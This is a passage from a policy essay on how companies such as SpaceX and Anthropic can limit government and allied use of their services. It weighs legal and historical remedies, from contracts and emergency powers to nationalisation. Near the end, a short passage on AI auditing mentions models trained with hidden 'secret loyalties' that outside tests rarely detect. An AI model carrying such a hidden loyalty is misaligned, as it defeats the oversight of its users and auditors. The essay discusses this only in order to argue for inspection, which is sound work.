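Pettit's theory also applies to governments. A state strong enough to protect people from private domination can dominate them itself, so he wants courts, elections, a free press and public protest to limit what it does. A defence secretary who can ruin any supplier that displeases him has the kind of power Pettit worries about.

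Good intentions don't stop a company from changing its own rules later. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, compares Anthropic to Frederick the Great, the 18th-century Prussian king who supported religious tolerance but left nothing to bind his successors to it. The essay is about the document that describes how Claude should behave. Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces that document, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. It can also change its usage policy freely until the policy becomes part of a signed contract.

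The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes a related idea, private government, in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015). She defines a government as existing wherever some people can give others orders backed by sanctions. It is private when the people it governs have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Her main example is the American workplace, though she says authoritarian states also treat their affairs as the rulers' private business.

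SpaceX's control over Ukrainian users fits this definition fairly well. The company sets the rules and can cut off anyone who breaks them, and Ukraine has no vote on the rules or their enforcement. Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon fits badly, because the Pentagon can leave and can punish the company.

Anderson's work also raises a problem for the argument from conscience. A company's refusal expresses the conscience of the few people who run it, while most employees have no say. Anyone who thinks the public is safer when many people can independently refuse should also want to protect engineers who refuse their employer's orders. Thousands more people could then refuse, and some of them might have objected to switching off Starlink at Kherson.

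### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose a defence ministry makes a lawful request for a satellite link for its attack drones, and five companies could provide it equally well. One company declines before signing anything because it has a published rule against guiding weapons. The ministry loses a few days at most. Most supporters of either position could accept this refusal, though Luckey might not. Each of the following cases changes one feature of this example.

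**The company refuses during a battle.** It signed the contract but cuts the link while the drones are in the air. Soldiers who planned around the link may die, and the company could have declined earlier. Daniel Newman, a technology analyst quoted by Newsweek, says that a provider's limits "belong in the contract before the first terminal ships". The argument from conscience is weak here unless the company has just learned that the ministry is doing something terrible, such as using the drones to bomb hospitals.

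**The owner decides case by case.** A ministry then has to guess what he will allow, and it has a reason to flatter him. If the company published a rule, the ministry could plan around it and outsiders could criticise it. A recruit can refuse to enlist without explaining why, but refusing without explanation is harder to justify for someone who controls an army's communications.

**If the order is unlawful**, both positions support refusing. Officials get their authority from the law, so winning an election does not entitle them to break it. But the company and the government may disagree about what the law permits.

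**Only one company can provide the link.** Its refusal now decides the matter for the whole country, which makes the argument from elections much stronger. But if the ministry were planning an abuse, this would be the only company whose refusal could stop it.

The strength of the argument from elections depends on who is at risk. If the ministry wanted to spy on its own citizens, the argument would be weaker, because officials could use the information against the journalists and opponents who help voters judge them. If the drones were defending a foreign ally, the argument would still favour the ministry over the company, but the ally's people would have no vote over either, so elections would not protect them. Pettit's theory would require a check that the ally could use itself, such as an enforceable right to notice.

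### Crimea, Anthropic and Starshield

| | Crimea, 2022 | Anthropic, 2026 | Starshield, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the customer know the limit in advance? | No | Yes | No |
| Was there a clear rule? | None that Ukraine knew of | Yes, though "mass surveillance" is vague | None that SpaceX has cited for Starshield |
| Could the customer switch in time? | No | Mostly, within about six months | No |
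| Could a court review the dispute? | Probably not at Ukraine's request | Yes | Only the US government could clearly sue |

Musk had a reasonable case for not wanting to help with the attack on Sevastopol, because Ukraine was asking for something new. Keeping the boundary secret is harder to defend, because that prevented Ukraine from planning around it.

Anthropic's refusal is the easiest of the three to defend because, as *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out, the Pentagon had already agreed to the limits. The best objection is that Anthropic had more power than an ordinary supplier because the Pentagon relied on Claude for classified work. Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions by phone would also have moved it from a fixed rule towards deciding case by case.

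The Starshield limits are very hard to justify as a private refusal, because Ukraine had no warning and no substitute. If someone in the White House ordered them, they were not a private refusal, but the argument from elections still counts against them, because voters cannot hold an official to account for an order that nobody admits giving.

### What both sides accept

Amodei wrote that the Department of War, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Luckey thinks somebody more tactful could probably have got the Pentagon to accept something equivalent to Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026). Under a compromise proposed in a Tech Policy Press essay, the Pentagon would have the final say over lawful uses, but some of the developer's safeguards would remain as a backstop against misuse and error.

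Four conditions make a refusal easier to defend under either argument. Advance notice gives the customer time to prepare, and public rules let outsiders object to a bad limit before anyone relies on it. Good substitutes let officials carry out their plan anyway. Court review lets both sides challenge a decision without cutting off a service or ruining a company. These conditions reduce the harm if a refusal is wrong, but they don't make it right, since a company could announce a bad rule well in advance.

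The government should also limit its response to a refusal. It can buy from someone else without trying to destroy the company. More than 30 former senior defence officials and technology policy leaders made a similar point to Congress in a letter described in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach*. They argued that one of the laws Hegseth used was intended by Congress to keep out foreign adversaries, not to penalise American companies for declining to remove safeguards.

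### Who decides what is lawful?

A contract that allows "any lawful use" does not settle who decides whether a use is lawful. The government's own lawyers usually decide first.

Sometimes a company thinks a legal practice should be illegal. Amodei gives the example of agencies buying detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. The argument from elections offers a good answer here, which is to change the law. Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, also favours new legal limits on military AI over trusting either party. Until the law changes, a company may still decline to take part.

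The choice is harder when the government says a programme is legal, the company believes it is not, and no court has ruled. Secrecy can delay a ruling for years, because people who do not know about a programme cannot sue over it. The National Security Agency began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in 2001. The programme's legal basis later changed, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised the collection.

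Supporters of the argument from elections would let the government continue until a court or Congress stops it, because the company's lawyers may be wrong and its executives may have political or commercial motives. Supporters of the argument from conscience would let the company stop cooperating until a court rules, because the abuse could be over by then or the government might ignore the ruling.

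One way to choose between them is to compare how much harm a mistake would do. A government can usually resume its work after a company wrongly withholds a mass surveillance tool for two months, but people may die if a company wrongly cuts off an air-defence link for one night. This favours letting companies refuse in the first case but not in the second. Many cases are less clear, because officials can say that surveillance prevents attacks. Somebody still has to decide how urgent the need is, and neither the government nor the company is impartial.

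## What governments can do about it, and what has worked before

In October 2026, US senators warned the White House that they would withhold their votes on its nominees until Ukraine's military had its satellite service back, according to h.ua's *Конгрес США закликав розширити контракт Starshield та відновити Starlink для України* (2026). Service recovered by 24 October, but Trump had also called Musk, so it is unclear how much the senators achieved. When the limits returned in November, 105 members of Congress demanded full access for Ukraine, according to УНН's *Конгрес США вимагає від адміністрації Трампа та SpaceX пояснень через обмеження Starshield* (2026). The limits were still in force at the end of November.

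Political pressure can end a single dispute, but it leaves the company with as much control as before. A lasting remedy has to transfer some of that control to someone else, and the options range from contracts, which transfer the least, to nationalisation, which transfers the most.

### Contracts

The owner of a network decides whatever the contract leaves open, so the simplest remedy is to leave less open. Four kinds of term would have mattered in Ukraine:

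- *Guaranteed service*: the company must provide a stated speed in stated areas, and pays for every day it fails to.
- *Notice*: it must warn the customer before changing the service, except in an emergency such as a cyberattack.
- *Logs*: it must record who asked for each change, who approved it and who made it, and the customer gets a copy.
- *Step-in rights*: the customer may take over operation if the company breaks the contract.

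In the November letter that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published, Shaheen and Coons told SpaceX to preserve its contract documents on availability, speed limits, geofencing, suspension, notice and the right to modify the service. The Pentagon could use the same list to draft its next contract.

A guarantee deters a company only if breaking it would cost more than the company stands to gain. In the first section's invented example, an 18-month cutoff would have cost the supplier 180 to win a concession worth 300. If the contract also made the supplier pay 50 for each month of deliberate outage, the cutoff would cost 180 + 50 × 18 = 1,080, and the threat would not be credible. A clause that only excuses the customer from paying during an outage adds no deterrent, because the supplier loses that income anyway. Even a large penalty may not stop an owner who wants to prevent a particular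 use and can afford to pay.

Keeping a shared log of who authorised each limit is cheap by comparison. On 19 October DeLauro and McCollum (2026), two senior Democrats on the House committee that funds the Pentagon, gave Hegseth 30 days to report who had authorised the limits and under what authority. With a shared log, he could have answered the same day. But he could also have withheld it, so Congress or Ukraine would need its own copy.

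Step-in rights are much harder to use. The Pentagon could not run Starlink without SpaceX's software, ground stations and engineers. It has a similar problem with the F-35 fighters it already owns, because it lacks some of the technical data it needs to maintain them independently of the manufacturer. The U.S. House of Representatives' annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on carrying out auditors' recommendations about that data.

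A more practical version would give the Pentagon control of the settings for its own terminals, so that SpaceX could not slow them without an officer's approval. In October, this rule would have stopped Musk from acting alone, but not from acting with someone at the Pentagon.

The main objection to contracts is that the company has to agree to the terms that restrain it. A government will get the best terms before it depends on the service, or when the supplier badly wants a new order. In 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked that the renewed Ukraine contract require SpaceX to do everything it could to stop illicit Russian use of Starlink, according to Defense Daily's *Sen. Warren Pressing DoD to Help Nix Russian Use of Starlink*. Russian troops kept using Starlink until February 2026. Either the Pentagon did not get the clause, or the clause had little effect while so many Ukrainian units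 also had unregistered terminals.

### The Space Force's commercial reserve

SpaceX's earlier limits in Ukraine made the Pentagon worry about its own access to the company's services. GovExec's *Pentagon Looking to Make Sure SpaceX Doesn’t Abandon Them in War* (2024) describes the Pentagon's interest in the type of contract used since the 1950s for the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft for use in a crisis and get peacetime government business in return. The military last activated that fleet in 2021, to evacuate people from Afghanistan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force’s Commercial Reserve Fleet Moves Out of Pilot Phase*.

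The Space Force's version is the Commercial Augmentation Space Reserve, or CASR. Companies join voluntarily and agree on terms and extra capacity before a crisis. More than a dozen representatives of the satellite communications industry attended its first war game, according to Sodders's account for the Space Force's acquisition command.

The reserve still does not cover communications. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Picks Six Companies for Commercial Reserve Fleet* that the Space Force announced the first operational contracts on 22 October, during the first round of Starshield limits. All six companies track objects in orbit, as did the four that shared $1.1 million in the 2025 pilot. YAC News found no change by 29 November.

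Colonel Tim Trimailo, who directs the office in charge, explained part of the delay in DefenseScoop's *Space Force advances towards operationalizing commercial reserve fleet in 2026*. He called communications "more complicated" than his office had first thought, and the risk of enemy interference had made the office reconsider including them. Somebody also has to pay if an enemy attacks a company's satellites because they are helping the US military, and ordinary insurance often excludes acts of war. Space Intel Report described this problem in April 2025.

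Adding communications would be useful in a war that needed more capacity than the Pentagon had bought. But Ukraine did not run out of capacity in October 2026, so a reserve contract would have helped only if it ruled out speed limits and covered allies as well as American forces.

### Second suppliers and public money

A government can also pay for an alternative before it needs one. Having other AI suppliers available helped the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

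A spare supplier is hard to justify when there is no dispute. In the invented example, the government lost 500 because it had no alternative. It would have lost at most 200 if it could have switched to an equally good rival in two months, so the rival was worth between 300 and 500 in that dispute. If the chance of such a dispute in any 18 months is one in ten, the rival is worth only 30 to 50 over that period, or roughly 2 to 3 a month, and a budget office could easily cut its funding. But this calculation leaves out later demands, and a supplier that has won once has good reason to make more.

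The Pentagon nearly gave up an alternative to SpaceX's Starshield in 2025. Senator Kevin Cramer said at a hearing that he had heard the Air Force might cancel plans for hundreds of communications satellites and use Starshield instead, according to GovExec's *Space Force may use SpaceX satellites instead of developing its own* (2025). The Space Force then requested no money for one batch of the satellites. Congress's defence negotiators recommended restoring $500 million, as Defense Daily's *Defense Authorizers Recommend $500 Million Put Back For SDA’s Tranche 3* reported.

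In August 2026 the Space Force awarded contracts for a military data network to five manufacturers. *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers* (Holmes, 2026) describes the aim as a more diverse design with several vendors. However, a single operator could still run the network and would be able to switch off the service.

Canada signed a US$1.9 billion contract with a domestic supplier, Telesat, for military communications in the Arctic (Jewett, 2026, *Telesat Expands Lightspeed Constellation for Arctic Military Satcom Program*). Telesat plans to launch its satellites on 15 of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rockets and start service in March 2028, according to Space Intel Report. SpaceX could therefore delay the service but not switch it off.

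For most countries, the main objection to owning a whole network is the price. They can spend less by owning a small system for their most important messages and renting the rest. Britain does something like this with Skynet, its military satellite system, which Owen mentions among Europe's options. A small system would keep a headquarters in touch with its commanders, but it would not steer thousands of small drones.

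### A duty to serve everyone

Legislatures have long required railways and telephone companies to serve all customers on equal terms. They extended this requirement to radio after a dispute similar to the one over Starlink.

From 1900 the Marconi company leased radio sets to ships and supplied the operators. It forbade these operators to exchange messages with users of rival equipment, except in emergencies. The company argued that competitors would otherwise get free use of coastal stations it had paid for. The rule also gave shipowners a strong reason to choose Marconi, which had the most stations. In March 1902 its stations refused to exchange messages with a German liner carrying Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the emperor's brother. Germany called an international conference the next year, but Britain and Italy, which had agreements with Marconi, held out.

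In November 1906, 27 countries signed a convention in Berlin that required coastal stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. It took effect in July 1908, six years after the incident with the prince. Governments did not make exchange between ships compulsory until 1912, in a new convention they signed less than three months after the Titanic sank.

The Marconi company kept its stations and remained a leader in the business. The governments had ended one abuse of a chokepoint without running the network themselves. They succeeded partly because they acted together, so no country had to risk losing the service alone. The governments that license Starlink could jointly make the same demand of SpaceX, which Ukraine could not safely make by itself.

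A duty of equal treatment might not have helped Ukraine in October 2026. SpaceX already applied a 100 mph cap to its ordinary mobile customers, so it could have said it was treating Ukraine like everyone else. That would have been harder to argue in November, because the cap then covered the front line and occupied land but not land that Ukraine held. Ukraine needed a guaranteed level of service, which equal treatment does not provide.

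This remedy also takes away a company's right to refuse. Had it applied to AI developers, it would have prohibited Anthropic's two restrictions on the military. Without an exception for illicit users, it would also have stopped SpaceX from blocking Russian terminals. It therefore suits an indispensable network better than a product with close substitutes.

The European Union has imposed a narrower duty on cloud companies. Since September 2025, its Data Act has required the companies to let customers leave with no more than two months' notice and to help them move. A ministry would still have to rewrite any software it had built around one provider.

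Competition law can force a dominant company to deal with its rivals, or break it up. It would be most useful if SpaceX refused to launch a competitor's satellites, and much less useful to a customer with a complaint about service. It is also slow. The US Justice Department sued the telephone company AT&T in 1974, and the break-up took effect ten years later.

### Emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. Its definition of national defence includes military aid to foreign countries, so orders for Ukraine could qualify. In October, members of both parties asked Hegseth to consider such powers, h.ua reported. They also wanted a larger Starshield contract, with no gap in service as Ukraine switched from commercial Starlink.

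The Act was designed for shortages and is a poor fit for a dispute over permitted uses. If SpaceX had too little capacity for all its customers, a priority order would put Ukraine ahead of cruise ships. But under the Act's regulations, a company can reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, and SpaceX could argue that a speed limit is one of those terms. Hegseth threatened to use the Act in a similar dispute with Anthropic but never did, so no court decided whether the Act can make a developer remove its restrictions.

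Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can take control of radio stations in a war or a national emergency and compensate the owners. Those stations probably include a satellite network's ground stations in the United States.

The US government has taken over a whole communications industry before. In July 1918, with the country at war and telegraph workers threatening to strike, Congress authorised President Woodrow Wilson to take control of the telephone and telegraph lines. The Post Office took them over on 1 August, 16 days after the resolution became law. The companies' managers kept running the lines under the postmaster general, Albert Burleson, who raised long-distance rates. Telephone operators in New England still went on strike for several days in April 1919. Congress then voted to return the lines, and the companies got them back a year after the takeover.

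Burleson could move quickly because the managers cooperated. If the government seized Starlink against Musk's wishes, it would need help from SpaceX's engineers, who know how to run the network and how to lock others out of it.

Emergency powers also belong to the president. Biden could have used them to overrule Musk at Kherson in 2022, but they would not have helped in October 2026 if someone in the White House had asked for the limits.

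### Public ownership

In October 2026 Meyerson called for the US government to nationalise SpaceX. He argues that Musk gained so much power because the government has spent about 45 years contracting out work it used to do itself, including shipbuilding and parts of the space programme. If the government had owned Starlink in 2022, Musk could not have ordered the Kherson cutoff.

Meyerson's comparison with Boeing suggests a smaller remedy, because the military controlled Boeing's bombers once it bought them. The government could own and operate a military network while still buying rockets from SpaceX, which would achieve much of what Meyerson wants. The separate systems that SpaceX is building for the government are a step in this direction, but Himes has threatened their funding.

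Buying all of SpaceX would be extremely expensive, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. SpaceX valued a 3% stake at about $53 billion, which puts the whole company at nearly $1.8 trillion. A government-owned SpaceX might also take fewer risks. Officials answerable to Congress might have given up after the company's first three rockets failed.

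A government can instead buy part of a company. *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has been taking stakes in private firms, and that a Senate version of the 2027 defence bill would restrict these investments and create a board to oversee them. An ordinary stake in SpaceX would give the government little control, because Musk has about 82% of the votes. A "golden share", which carries a veto over particular decisions, could give it more control for less money. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025. A golden share in SpaceX could let the government veto any decision to cut off service to an army.

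The British state took control of the East India Company and its territories in stages over 85 years. By 1772 the company governed Bengal and collected its taxes, but was close to bankruptcy. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773 and in return gave ministers the right to see its political and military correspondence. In 1784 Parliament gave a government board the power to direct the company's policy in India. It ended most of the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trade in 1833. The Crown took over the company's territories in 1858, after a rebellion that began in 1857.

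The British state was slow to control the East India Company partly because it had financial reasons to protect it. From 1767 the company had agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and some members of Parliament owned its shares. Parliament's best opportunities to impose controls came when the company's charter expired, about every 20 years, because the company needed Parliament to renew it. Governments could create similar opportunities by giving satellite licences and service contracts firm end dates.

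| Case | What triggered action | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Marconi | A snub to a German prince in 1902 | Six years until the convention took effect |
| American telephones and telegraphs | War and a threatened strike in 1918 | 16 days from the resolution to the takeover |
| East India Company | Near-bankruptcy in 1772, then rebellion in 1857 | A year to the first controls, 86 to a full takeover |

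In each case governments waited for a crisis before acting, although people had been complaining about Marconi and the East India Company for years. The United States acted fastest, during a war and with the companies' cooperation. Governments took longest when they had financial or contractual ties to the company. The Pentagon's reliance on SpaceX is closer to these slower cases.

### Remedies for AI developers

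A government that owns a network can decide whether to shut it off. If it owns a copy of an AI model, it will not learn from that alone what the developer trained the model to do, so outsiders need to be able to inspect the company's internal work.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

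Evaluators inside a company could notice that a few executives had reserved the strongest model for themselves, which outside testers would probably miss. But these evaluators are there by agreement and, unlike bank examiners, have no legal powers, so they can only report what they find. Even legal powers may not be enough. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's bank supervision in 2009, found its examiners too deferential to the banks.

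Auditors checking a model for secret loyalties need to see its training data, because outside tests rarely detected such loyalties in experiments. They also need to confirm that the company used that data to train the model it delivered. Developers will object that this access exposes their most valuable secrets. A government that retrains its own copy should have to accept an audit too, since an official could plant a loyalty as easily as an executive could.

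Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing access to the most capable AI among several institutions. If the executive branch had a model that could search millions of documents for legal loopholes, Congress's auditors and the courts would need an equally capable model to check the executive's work. Extra copies cost little compared with training the model, but each is another target for theft. Shared access would not have solved the Starshield dispute, because Congress lacked SpaceX's records rather than the ability to analyse them.

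### When the government holds the switch

When a government takes control of infrastructure from a company, that control usually goes to the executive branch. In the minerals talks of 2025, American negotiators reportedly threatened Ukraine with a Starlink shutoff that only SpaceX could carry out. If the US government had owned Starlink, it could have carried out the threat without Musk. Nationalisation would have protected Ukraine from Musk in 2022 but left it more exposed to the US government in 2025. Indians were in a similar position in 1858, when control of India passed from the East India Company to the British Parliament, because they could not vote for either.

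The 1918 takeover also strengthened the executive at home. Burleson was already using his control of the mail to suppress anti-war publications when he gained control of the telephones and telegraphs. South Dakota tried to stop him from raising telephone rates within the state and lost in the Supreme Court.

In 1783, the British politician Charles James Fox proposed to put the East India Company under seven commissioners, all of them his political allies. His opponents warned that the company's jobs and money would keep his party in power. George III persuaded the House of Lords to reject the bill, then dismissed the government. The law that passed the next year instead let ministers direct policy and left most appointments to the company.

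A modern law could divide control over a military satellite service. Any order to limit the service would have to be in writing and come from a named official, and Congress would get a copy within a day. The order would expire after, say, 30 days unless Congress renewed it. An official could still act in an emergency, but it would be illegal to limit the service through an informal phone call to a founder. A Congress controlled by the president's party might approve whatever he did, but its members would have to do so on the record.

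Courts provide another check. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress to do so. Courts are much less useful to an ally's drone pilots, who may have no right to sue and cannot wait eight weeks for a ruling.

### Proposals pending in December 2026

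The defence bill was the main opportunity for new rules. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published on 8 December also covers the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Vincent (2026) reports in *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future* that earlier drafts would have repealed the laws that established the Space Development Agency, which buys many of the Pentagon's communications satellites. The agency hoped to keep some of its decision-making power.

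Two other Senate bills deal with government pressure. Law360's *Senate Committee Soon Taking Up Anti-Jawboning Bill* describes one against officials who exert undue influence over news organisations and social media platforms. A committee vote is due on 16 September. If the bill also covered satellite and AI companies, it would address the kind of informal request that may have led to the Starshield limits. Law360's *Satellites Could Beam Data To War Zones Under Senate Bill* describes the other, an older proposal that would let agencies buy satellite dishes and service for war zones but forbid them to compel a provider. It would pay for another emergency supply like Ukraine's in 2022, but the company could still refuse to provide it.

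Some members of Congress want to use federal funding to put pressure on Musk's businesses. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, Silicon Valley members promised that the next Congress would scrutinise this funding. They questioned whether SpaceX should get more than $700 million to provide rural broadband. Withholding the money would cost SpaceX income but give nobody else a say over Starshield, and some rural households might wait longer for a connection.

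In mid-November, Shaheen and Coons were waiting for SpaceX's answers and had not yet decided whether to propose a law on Starlink and Starshield. Shaheen, Thom Tillis and Dick Durbin, three of the senators listed in Anadolu Agency's *US senators seek Pentagon watchdog probe into reported Starshield disruptions in Ukraine* (2026), will have retired by the time Democrats take control of the Senate in January, so Coons and the new committee chairs will have to take over the inquiry.
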